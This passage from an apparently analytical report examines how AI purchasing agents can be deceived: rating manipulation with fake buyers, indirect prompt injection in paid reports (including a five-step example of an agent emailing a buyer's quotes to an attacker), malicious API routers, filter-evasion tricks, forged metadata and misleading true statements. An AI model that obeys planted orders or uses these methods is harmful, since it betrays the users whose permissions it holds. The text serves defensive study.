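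The theorem assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the hostile seller. Ramji and colleagues justify this by saying that such a payment would reflect real service. But if F and G are real customers, the failure-rate seller scores 8 without spending anything on an attack, and it still has that score when supplier B offers it a bribe. The theorem does not cover a service that sells accurate reports for a year and then sells one false report.

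A second assumption is that the attacker owns none of the sellers the agent already uses. Suppose the agent once spent $5 on weather data from a service that the attacker secretly runs. A hundred fake customers can each pay $5 to the weather service and $5 to the hostile failure-rate seller, and the attacker keeps all of the money. By the formulas above, the sum and amplified ratings would both rise to 500. At the researchers' rate, the fees on those 200 payments would be $3.40. The flow rating would rise only to 5, but it almost never picks the right seller. An attacker could do this by running one cheap, honest service that agents have good reason to buy from.

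Treating a payment as an endorsement is also questionable. On x402 the buyer pays before it reads the report, and Anduin has no way to record a complaint. A payment from a customer who received rubbish and never came back still counts in the seller's favour. That may matter a great deal, because 51% of the buyer–seller pairs in the data had only one payment between them. When Ramji and colleagues instead counted the different days on which a buyer had paid a seller, the amplified rating's success rose to 25.5%. Repeat purchases are better evidence of satisfaction, and faking them takes time as well as fees. But they don't show that the information was true, since an agent that believed a false failure rate would also be satisfied and might return every week.

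The test can't detect this problem, because it scores a rating on how well it predicts what buyers do next. If ten agents in a row buy from a persuasive liar, a rating that sends the eleventh to the same seller counts as a success.

Some of the buyers may not have chosen their sellers. Ling and colleagues found that 85% of x402 payments on Base stayed within groups of linked wallets. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but they describe no filter for linked groups. If an operator directs a batch of its own wallets to the same new service, any method based on fellow customers will predict the later wallets' moves from the earlier ones. Nobody has measured how much of the 22.8% comes from wallets directed in this way.

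A new buyer gets no ratings, because it has no known sellers. A new seller gets none until somebody on a route buys from it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved services, which means trusting whoever approves the services.

A single score shared by all buyers would spare new ones this wait. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes such a score, called TraceRank. It also treats payments as endorsements but weights them by the payer's reputation, which comes from outside evidence such as trading results or standing on a social network. Payments from wallets without a reputation add nothing to the score. In the paper's example, 50 experienced traders who spend $5,000 on a background-check service outweigh 10,000 fresh wallets that spend $10,000 on a spam service.

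Payments from empty wallets can still lower a service's score, because TraceRank's formula takes a weighted average of its payers' scores. If each of the 50 traders paid $100, a rival could halve the service's score with about 23,200 one-cent payments, or $232 in all. Shi and Joo don't estimate the cost of attacks or report any tests. Whoever assigns the starting reputations also decides the ranking for every buyer.

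### Limiting the loss instead of ranking the sellers

An agent could also accept that it will sometimes choose badly and limit what it can lose. Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve for this purpose. It adapts Bazaar's credit network to work without a marketplace operator. A program on a blockchain records who trusts whom, and for how much, and releases a payment only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller.

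A five-cent payment reserves five cents of trust on each link of its route, so two payments can never rely on the same credit. The buyer's feedback then has the same effects as in Bazaar. Together, honest agents can never have more money at risk with hostile sellers than the total trust they have extended to those sellers. This limit did not change when Zhang and colleagues added as many as 10,000 fake identities to their test networks. Under two spending rules based on public totals, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes.

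In AgentValve, a new seller can buy its first trust by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount it will be trusted with. That trust comes from a few founding members whom everyone assumes to be honest, much like EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. A new buyer can make its first payment through one of them. AgentValve can therefore serve newcomers that Anduin cannot rate, but somebody has to choose the founding members.

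Hostile buyers can also do damage, because a false complaint destroys trust between the honest agents along the route. AgentValve limits this damage by capping route length. With a limit of ten links, each dollar that hostile buyers pay to honest agents can destroy at most $9 of trust.

The protection is expensive for small purchases. Processing a payment on Ethereum between two agents that already directly trust each other costs about 4 to 21 cents, so the fee on a five-cent report could be four times its price. Trust was also scarce in a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links that Zhang and colleagues built from real Ethereum payments. For 44% of the payments they tried, no combination of routes had enough capacity. Nearly all payments went through in larger and denser simulated networks, but no such market exists yet.

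Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the money at risk at one moment and does not limit losses over time. If a buyer does not notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the reserved trust returns and the seller can cheat again. A buyer that believes a false failure rate may even leave positive feedback, which gives the seller five cents more trust than it had before.

The two systems could work together, since Anduin limits how much rank an attacker can gain per dollar spent and AgentValve limits how much a bad choice can cost. Neither limit applies to the order the manufacturer places after reading the report. For a single five-cent report, AgentValve protects the manufacturer no better than an ordinary spending cap.

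A cautious buyer could apply Bazaar's rule to the value of the decision instead of the price of the report. It would then place a $100,000 order based on an unfamiliar seller's report only if at least $100,000 of trust could flow to that seller. But the flow can never exceed what the buyer has spent, and the biggest spender among Anduin's 813 test buyers had spent $12,612. Under this rule, none of them could have relied on an unfamiliar seller's report for a $100,000 order.

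## Orders hidden in the delivered content

Ratings and credit limits apply before the report arrives. The report may contain an instruction along with the failure rates, and the buying agent may follow it.

### Why a model can mistake data for an order

A language model receives its whole context as one stream of text, with markers showing where each part came from. Developers train models to follow instructions from the user rather than from tool output. But the model still has to infer from the whole text which sentences to act on, and nothing in its design prevents it from acting on a sentence in the delivered report.

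Older software had a similar problem. Websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Programmers can now send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation inside it, although developers can build some into the software around it.

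Training models to ignore every instruction in bought text would make them less useful. An honest report might include an instruction to divide its figures by the hours of testing, and a user might ask an agent to follow the steps in a manual. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a web article that the security company Palo Alto Networks published in March 2026, begins with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses, and a sensible agent would obey that instruction.

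Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They called it *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker puts the order in something the model will read later instead of typing it into the chat. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who studied the attack through a large public competition, mention that agents now process outside material such as emails, documents and code repositories. A report that the buyer has requested and paid for can also carry such an order.

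### From the report to an email nobody requested

Suppose the manufacturer's agent holds the three suppliers' quotes and can send email. A hostile seller could steal the quotes like this:

1. The agent asks for failure rates and names the part and the three suppliers. The seller guesses that the buyer already has their quotes.
2. The seller delivers a believable table of failure rates. Below it is a paragraph that looks like a routine condition of using the data and asks the reader to send the quotes to an outside address.
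3. The agent's software adds the report to the context, marked as tool output. The model reads the paragraph while deciding what to do next and takes it for part of the job.
4. The model writes a *tool call*, a structured command that tells the software to send an email with the quotes attached. The software sends the email, because it has no way to tell whose wishes the command serves.
5. The model returns to the failure rates and recommends a supplier. The manufacturer reads a sensible recommendation and has no reason to check the sent mail.

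The seller did not have to break into anything, because the agent used permissions that the manufacturer had given it. The same method could make the agent pay an invoice, recommend supplier B or give the seller a high rating. The damage depends on what the agent can do. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers use a planted order to extract private data without the user clicking anything.

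### How often these attacks succeed

AI developers publish some of their test results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the agent's behaviour as the test defines it. These are some of the rates for models released since late 2025:

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
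| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks | 3.77% on average | – |
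| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks | 2.87% | – |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports the rates for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The GPT-5.6 result is from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, so 2.87% succeeded.

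The fair comparison in the table is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, where the success rate of attacks after 15 attempts fell by more than half. The thirtyfold difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 is not a reliable measure of improvement, because the two models faced different tests and different numbers of attempts. The security firm Gray Swan built the newer benchmark with Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI institutes. It has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and it replaced the older benchmark because Claude models had come close to the best possible score there. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol with its own attacks, so the figures do not show that Claude resists better.

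A model's resistance also varies with the kind of work. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it operated a computer through the screen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That test covered Anthropic's own software, and a developer who connects the same model to a wallet may not have the same protections. For coding, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) gives success rates of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 for adaptive attackers with 200 attempts at each scenario.

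Buyers have less information about some other models. When VentureBeat compared developers in mid-2026, Anthropic had published results for four kinds of agent work, most of them broken down by number of attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test with known attacks, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

### What a low rate means over thousands of purchases

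If each hostile report succeeds with probability *p*, and an agent reads *n* of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At the 0.2% rate for Opus 5, an agent that reads a thousand hostile reports has an 86% chance of obeying at least one. Most sellers are presumably honest, so the agent would have to buy many more than a thousand reports to read that many hostile ones. If a fraction *h* of purchases are hostile, *hp* takes the place of *p*. These are the chances of at least one success if one purchase in a hundred contains a planted order:

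| Purchases | At 0.2% per hostile report | At 2.87% per hostile report |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 86% | Almost certain |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is not quite true. For Opus 4.5, a 4.7% success rate per attempt should give a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Attacks probably always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. The formula therefore fits an agent that buys many different things better than one that faces repeated attacks on the same task.

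Other considerations favour the attacker. A seller can rent the model it expects its buyers to use, test hundreds of planted orders in private and sell only content containing one that worked. The buyer then receives a single attempt, but the chance that it succeeds may be closer to the success rate for repeated attempts. These tests are imperfect because the seller doesn't know what else is in the buyer's context, though the buyer's question gives it a good idea of the task.

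Buyers also pay the seller for every attempt. A seller that hides an order in 10,000 reports and sells them for five cents each earns $500. If 0.2% of the buying agents obey the order, that is about twenty agents. If some of the other 9,980 notice it and warn people, the seller can return under a new name.

### Orders found on live web pages

The table's assumption that one purchase in a hundred is hostile is a guess. The best evidence that people are planting orders for agents comes from the open web. Unit 42 found 22 techniques for planting them on live pages. Some orders were pranks meant to make the model write something irrelevant. Others were meant to make agents recommend a phishing site, carry out unauthorised transactions or destroy data.

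In one case from December 2025, a page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount contained hidden instructions for AI ad reviewers to approve the page. Unit 42 believes this was the first such attack found in use, but it knows of no confirmed case of one fooling a working ad reviewer.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a similar collection from the security company Forcepoint. One page contained a payment link and complete steps for paying a fixed $5,000. Forcepoint's researcher considered it a working weapon rather than a test because the instructions were so specific. Other pages contained orders for agents to delete files or reveal a secret key. A milder order was to credit a particular person for the content and recommend him for consulting work, much as a seller of reports might ask for a good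 rating.

These discoveries show intent but give little evidence of success, since the article describes no payment that an agent actually made. A seller on x402 knows that its customer can spend money, because the customer has just paid, while someone who hides orders in a web page can't be sure that a visiting agent can. A spending cap would block a $5,000 transfer, but it would not stop the agent from emailing the quotes.

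### Training the model and filtering the text

A developer can train a model to resist planted orders by showing it many attacks and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. How well the model resists depends on the attacks used in training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. OpenAI says that its latest models already scored near the maximum on common tests, so it needed a stronger attacker to find the remaining weaknesses before release.

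According to TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat. Its average failure rate for orders hidden in outside content was about 75 times higher. One likely reason is that the model is supposed to read outside content closely and use it, so it can't treat all of it with suspicion. Results against GPT-Red may make any model that trained against it look more robust than it is.

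The other common defence is a filter, a separate program that checks incoming text and blocks or flags anything that looks like an attack. It can easily catch crude orders. Forcepoint found that many planted orders used the same few phrases, such as a demand that the model ignore its previous instructions. Unit 42 describes ways to evade a filter, including writing the order in another language, encoding it in several layers, and splitting it into pieces that look harmless separately. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, safeguards reduced attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

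An order to an agent may be harder for a filter to catch in a paid report than on a web page. People visit web pages too, so attackers hide their orders from view, for example in text of zero size, and a filter can treat hidden text as a warning sign. When only an agent will read a report, the seller doesn't need to hide the order and can write it in ordinary sentences that look like part of the document.

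Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined twelve published defences, including trained resistance and filters. In the original papers, most had attack success rates near zero. The researchers used *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and keeps revising the attack until it works. They got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

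Developers have since made their own tests more demanding. GPT-Red serves as a capable attacker in the developer's own testing, and the 0.41% rate for Claude Fable 5 comes from adaptive attacks. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are older than these models, so the 90% figure does not estimate how often an attack would succeed today, but it is a good reason to doubt a low rate from a test that used a fixed list of attacks. The Decoder notes that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

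Another problem is attacks that no tester thought of. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) suspect that safety training mainly covers tricks that work on people. They used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 strange negotiating tactics, such as citing an invented treaty on coffee prices. They had a buyer agent try the tactics on a seller agent with ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer.

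In 1,000 rounds without manipulation tactics, GPT-5 agents always agreed on a price that left both sides better off. When the tactics were used, the seller sometimes accepted less than $4 a bean. The tactics were mostly false claims and pressure, with few direct orders, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about planted instructions. But it shows that a model can resist familiar manipulation and still give in to tactics a person would find absurd.

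### Intermediaries that rewrite the agent's commands

Some agents also buy access to the models they run on from a *router*, an intermediary that resells access to several developers' models through one address. The agent sends its whole context to the router, which forwards it to a model and returns the model's reply. The router can read and change everything in both directions, so it can forward the context unaltered and then replace the command in the model's reply with its own.

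Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 routers from online shops, including sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the commands they returned.

The researchers also sent passwords and keys through the routers as bait. Seventeen routers used, or tried to use, the credentials for Amazon's cloud service, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key had passed through it. These real thefts from the researchers' own accounts are much stronger evidence of harm than orders found on web pages.

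Two of the routers attacked only under certain conditions. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that one changed nothing until it had handled 50 requests, while the other attacked only sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A buyer who tested either router briefly would have seen no tampering. The sample may also have included routers whose conditions the researchers never met, so the count of nine is best read as a minimum.

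About 2% of the routers altered commands, but that rate may not hold for other kinds of seller. The free routers came from informal communities, where cheats may be more common than among established companies. The paid sample was also only 28 routers, and one case in 28 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

An honest router can also be dangerous if someone else gains control of it. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router. These versions collected credentials and wallets from the systems that installed them. Routers can buy from other routers as well, and customers usually see only the first one in the chain.

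Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as decoys to see where such a chain might lead. Other people's traffic soon passed through them. It included 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without approval. The people running those agents probably didn't know that their work was going through a stranger's server. A buyer of failure rates could have the same problem if its seller gets the figures from someone else without saying so.

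Trained resistance can't help here, because the model never sees the planted command. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, measured what happens next. They put a hostile router in front of four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, and used 400 malicious samples in four increasingly subtle forms:

| What the router did | What a person reviewing the reply would see |
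|---|---|
| Replaced the model's reply with a malicious command | A command with no explanation |
| Added the command to the real reply | A true account of the other commands, with one extra |
| Added the command and rewrote the explanation | An explanation that matches the command |
| Generated a new reply, blending the model's honest wording with the attack | A natural reply with the command built in |

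Without extra protection, none of the agents stopped any of the attacks. That isn't surprising, since an agent's software is built to carry out whatever commands appear in the model's reply. The result shows what a hostile router can do once an agent is using it, but doesn't show how many routers are hostile.

Fu and colleagues also tried restricting the agent to a list of approved commands and having another model review each reply. Both measures helped, but neither fully prevented the attacks. Liu and colleagues tested similar checks on the buyer's side, along with a permanent log for later investigation. Help Net Security points out that all such checks can examine a command but can't confirm that the model wrote it.

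### How a planted order spreads

An order hidden in a purchased report can still influence an agent after the report is deleted. Many agents keep notes between tasks, and an agent that reads a hostile report might record, as a useful tip, that it should consult this seller before choosing any supplier. A month later, the agent would read that note as its own advice, perhaps during a task in which it has permission to spend much more.

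Agents also pass text to one another. The manufacturer's purchasing agent might summarise the report for an agent that handles payments. If the summary includes the planted order, the payments agent receives it from an agent it works with and has no sign that an outsider wrote it.

Suppose each agent that obeys such an order passes it to *c* others, and each of those obeys with probability *p*. The order tends to spread when *cp* is greater than 1. If agents obeyed at GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, each one that obeyed would have to pass the order to at least 35 others. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, it would have to reach more than 500. Few agents write to that many others, so the order should usually die out.

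But those rates come from tests of outside content, and an agent may be more likely to follow a message from another agent in the same company. Also, if many of the company's agents run on the same model, an order that has worked on one of them is much more likely than the average order to work on the rest.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) directly tested how malicious messages spread between agents. According to copilot-autogent's *What Red-Teaming Misses When Agents Talk to Each Other*, the test used an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each representing a person. The agents ran on models ranging from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class and could use forums, private messages, a marketplace and a reputation system. Huang and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, report that single malicious messages travelled through more than 100 agents, circulated for over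 twelve minutes and used more than 100 model calls.

The attacks relied on normal agent behavior, such as forwarding messages and following requests from peers. A message that reaches 100 agents has not necessarily harmed 100 people, and some of the models were already old at the time. But the agents kept passing the messages on, which a test of a single agent would not have revealed. OpenAI now tests for a related problem, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended engagement with messages from external agents.

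When an order spreads from one agent to another, it also becomes harder to find out who was responsible. If the payments agent sends money to the wrong account, its records will show a request from the purchasing agent. The manufacturer would have to search through the purchasing agent's messages and notes to find the five-cent report, and by then the seller may have closed its wallet.

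## False content that contains no orders

An agent that never obeys a planted order can still recommend the wrong supplier, because it does the job the manufacturer gave it using facts the seller chose. No strange email or payment follows, so nobody has a reason to recheck the five-cent report.

The seller can mislead the agent in several ways:

| Method | What the failure-rate report might contain |
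|---|---|
| *Forged metadata*: text that the model takes for a trusted label or record | A passage laid out like the result of an earlier check on supplier B |
| *False information*: untrue content that works by being believed | A failure rate for B that is half the real one |
| True content, selected or presented to mislead | B's results from a test that lasted a week, with no mention of its length |

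### Text that passes for a trusted label

Tools often attach labels to the content they return. When an agent reads email, for example, the sender writes the body but the mail service supplies the sender's address, so the agent has good reason to trust the address more. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the address trusted data and the body untrusted data.

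In one attack, the body of an email contains text that looks like the start of another email, with a different sender's address. Ordinary software still processes this as one email, because it follows exact rules about which punctuation marks end a field. But a language model infers the structure from the text as a whole, so it may treat the one email as two, even if the imitation isn't exact.

Choi and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with questions such as who wrote the first comment in a list. The models gave the planted answer in 31% to 43% of attempts when the data was in JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33% to 100% when the data described the buttons and links on a web page. With JSON, changing the punctuation in the forgery made little difference to how often GPT-5.2 gave the planted answer. With web-page data, an exact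 forgery succeeded 100% of the time, while inexact ones succeeded 20% to 53% of the time.

The researchers also tried the attack on an agent running GPT-5.2 that handled simulated email, banking and travel tasks. With no added defences, forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for planted orders. With various defences added, the highest success rates were 50.0% for forged data and 0.7% for planted orders. Many of these defences check for orders, or for actions that depart from the user's task, and forged data need not involve either.

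This comparison probably makes agents look safer from planted orders than they are. The 935 orders came from an existing public benchmark, while Choi and colleagues wrote the 108 forgeries for their study. A model may do better against attacks that its developers have had time to study.

The forgeries also worked on several commercial browser and coding agents. In one demonstration, a fake button described in a product review led a browser agent to click the real "Buy" button. In another, a coding agent approved a change without inspecting it because the change's description contained a fake record of an inspection. Asking the user for approval did not prevent this, since the agent's explanation repeated the mistake.

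The study assumes that the tool is honest and that only some of the content it carries is hostile. A hostile seller writes the entire reply, so every field in it is untrusted. If the failure-rate report has a field for the name of the testing laboratory, the seller can enter a respected name without imitating any punctuation. The 31% to 43% success rate doesn't indicate how often an agent would believe that name.

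Forgery helps a seller more when it imitates something from outside the seller's own reply. The report could include a fake record of the agent looking up supplier B in a safety register, or a fake second report from a different seller. The demonstration with the coding agent shows that a fake record can work, but not how often.

### What agents do with a plausible false figure

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often agents pass on falsehoods. They gave 14 models factual questions to answer with web search, documents to summarise with another agent's help, and arithmetic problems to solve with a program that runs code. They then changed the part of each tool's output that the answer depended on. One altered search result named a former German chancellor as the current one.

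The models repeated plausible false content in 68% of their answers for search, 40% for the other agent's summaries and 36% for arithmetic. The researchers also gave some of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which repeated the false answer about half the time.

An agent that uses a tool because it lacks the answer has little reason to doubt the result. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a separate analysis of questions that a model had answered correctly without a tool. False search results still replaced the right answer 56% of the time on average, and 33% to 40% of the time for the four models in the extra test. The models accepted false answers more often for facts that change quickly. The manufacturer's agent probably has no prior knowledge of these suppliers' failure rates, so it would have even less reason to doubt a false figure.

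Some agents noticed a problem but repeated the false content anyway. In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen models gave the false result, one mentioned a conflict in its reasoning 88% of the time and the other 96%. But across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content warned the user. A manufacturer who reads only the final recommendation would miss most of these doubts.

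Asking the same seller again is a weak check, because a hostile seller would repeat its figure. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, found that retries helped agents when a tool gave bad data once, but when the tool kept giving bad data, agents sometimes adopted the wrong answer even after checking it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that persistently misleading results can leave an agent worse off than having no evidence, so the manufacturer might do better to choose from the quotes alone.

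Newer models have the same weakness when they make forecasts. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, placed one invented news article in the context of five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The article reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, depending on the model. A genuine article in the same position changed the forecast a third as often.

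Telling the models to look for fabrications would not have solved the problem. When Zhang and Stadie asked whether an article was fabricated, the models classified the invented articles as fabricated, but also nearly half of the genuine ones. The damage also didn't show up in average accuracy, because the false articles improved forecasts whenever the attacker happened to push them in the right direction. A manufacturer that judges its agent by average results could therefore miss the manipulation.

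### Fabricated news compared with planted orders

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compares the effects of false information and planted orders on the same agent. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, received prices, market indicators and news about a company, and decided whether to buy, sell or hold its shares. The researchers wrote 62 short templates for false information and collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares.

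The main comparison used 25 of the templates. False information changed 62% of decisions, while planted orders changed 14%.

| What the researchers added | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One invented event | 79% |
| A panel of invented market indicators | 65% |
| Invented agreement among several sources | 62% |
| A few selected indicators, with a request to rely on them alone | 53% |
| A vague claim that opinion about the stock had shifted | 51% |
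| Planted orders of all types | 14% |

Two of the invented events, the arrest of a company's chief executive and the resignation of its finance chief, changed the agent's decision every time on all 15 stocks. Wang and Saxena explain that false news influences the agent more than an order to ignore its instructions does because its developer has told it to treat news as evidence and act on it. A buyer of failure rates is in the same position, since it bought the report to use it.

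The 62% figure is a poor estimate of how current agents would behave, because GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model. The measure also counted any change of decision, including changes the attacker would not have wanted. In separate tests with invented events, 87% of the changes were in the intended direction. The comparison also slightly understated the effect of planted orders, because some called for misusing tools that the agent did not have. Excluding those raises the 14% figure to 16%.

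Wang and Saxena tested newer models on smaller sets of attacks, chosen because they had worked well on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item labelled as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. These results show that newer models can also be swayed by false content, but because the attacks were preselected, they don't show how often the full set would succeed.

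### Why sounding credible helps

Small changes of wording made a large difference in the trading study. The report of the chief executive's arrest changed the agent's decision every time when it cited federal investigators and presented the arrest as breaking news. When Wang and Saxena removed either the source or the urgency, the report never changed the decision, although the alleged arrest was the same. The agent seems to have responded to how the report sounded. But the test was small, because they tried each template on one stock and ran each wording five times.

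Other studies found that the name of a source matters much less. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu (2026) planted invented news for forecasters running on small open models and found that the claimed publisher made no difference. Yang and colleagues attached source labels to false search results and told six models to take the labels into account. On average, the models repeated the false answer 71% to 72% of the time whether the label was Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X, compared with 75% without labels. Marking the result as low-reliability reduced the rate only to 70%.

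Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading agent pays attention to cues about a source that a forecaster ignores. The studies also used different models and wordings, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Both results are a concern for buyers, because an agent that trusts impressive names is easy to fool and one that ignores names will not discount a bad source. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier large test in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

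There is stronger evidence that models respond to the appearance of careful research. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a simulated workplace discussion in which four sources estimated a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. When one source disagreed with the rest, the models gave it much more weight if it described a sensible method, and more still if it added statistics.

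Pradhan and Goley then replaced the statistics with impossible ones, such as a range of uncertainty far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. The impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. The models nearly always spotted the narrow range when they reviewed that claim by itself, but in the discussion they questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases, and they often endorsed the source anyway.

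Instructions to check the statistics made some models rely less on impossible figures, but also less on valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, though GPT-5.4 was somewhat better at telling the two apart. On their scale, 0 means the model followed the other sources and 1 means it adopted the dissenting source's estimate. A checklist that named the exact flaws lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.48 to 0.26 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they were valid.

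A real buyer would not know which flaw to put on the checklist, and a competent liar would avoid impossible figures. The seller of the failure-rate report can add a sample size, a margin of error and a paragraph about its testing method without testing any parts. These details make an honest report more useful, so the agent can't simply ignore them.

### What the buyer's question gives away

Whether a lie works can also depend on what the agent was about to do. In the trading study, panels of invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would have bought. When the agent was about to buy, its real indicators already supported buying, and the invented panel usually did not outweigh them.

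Part of the gap comes from how Wang and Saxena measured success. The panel they give as an example predicts a rise in the share price, so an agent that is already buying has no reason to change its decision. They also compared ten stocks with five others on a single day, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result illustrates a difficulty for attackers, because a lie that would change one agent's decision may have no effect on another's.

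A seller that has read the agent's question can tailor false information to the agent's decision. When Wang and Saxena showed an agent false news about one company while it was considering another, only 7% of its decisions changed. The attacker in Zhang and Stadie's study knew only the forecasting question but still wrote articles that reversed most of the opposing forecasts.

The wording of the agent's question may reveal its preference as well as the suppliers' names. If it asks whether B is reliable enough to justify a higher price, the seller learns that the agent favours B but may reject it over the price. Slightly exaggerating B's reliability might then be enough to make the agent choose B. If the agent seems to prefer A, the seller could invent a defect in A's parts.

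A seller that sees the question can also tell when it doesn't need to lie. If the true figures already favour B, a service that B secretly controls can improve its own reputation by sending an honest report. Nobody has measured how much this tailoring would add to a paid seller's success.

### Misleading with true statements

Psychologists call misleading someone with true statements *paltering*. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, tested whether one such sentence could change a model's conclusion. They had 18 models answer questions about medical research or judge whether code was secure. For each question, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote up to ten sentences that were meant to use only facts from the original material but cast doubt on whether those facts supported the right answer. The models still had all the original evidence.

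In one case, the added sentence correctly noted that the code stored some data within the space set aside for it. The model then judged all of the code safe, with 98% confidence, even though it contained a different security flaw. A seller of failure rates could do something similar by truthfully mentioning that supplier A's figures date from before it moved to a new factory. The agent might then disregard A's good record, even if the new factory is just as good.

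An attacker who could try all ten sentences on each question overturned 55% of the correct answers from commercial models and 80% of those from open models. The figure for open models exaggerates the effect. Before the attack, they answered only 54% of the code questions correctly, and guessing would have scored 50%, so many of the correct answers they abandoned were probably lucky guesses.

A seller would usually have only one attempt with each buyer. An attacker that had to choose a sentence without seeing how the victim reacted still overturned 21% to 37% of correct answers from two GPT-5.6 models, depending on the model and the subject.

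Checking whether each sentence was true gave little protection. Hu and colleagues had Luna check the sentences that had changed its own answers. In 83% of the medical cases and 91% of the code cases, it accepted the sentence as supported by the source and also failed to identify it as the attacker's addition. Luna had also written the sentences, so a different judge might have caught more of them.

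*Lying with Truths* (2026) describes a team of agents that selects true fragments, arranges them to suggest a false conclusion and spreads them through fake publishers. A seller with several storefronts could do the same with separate reports that would each pass a fact-check.

### Changing how the facts look

In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether presentation alone can influence an agent. They ran a simulated market in which agents set prices for two or three competing firms. In each test, they reformatted the numbers, reordered the firms or added a sentence of commentary in the market information given to one firm's agent. None of these changes told the agent what price to set. A company that supplies market data would be well placed to make them.

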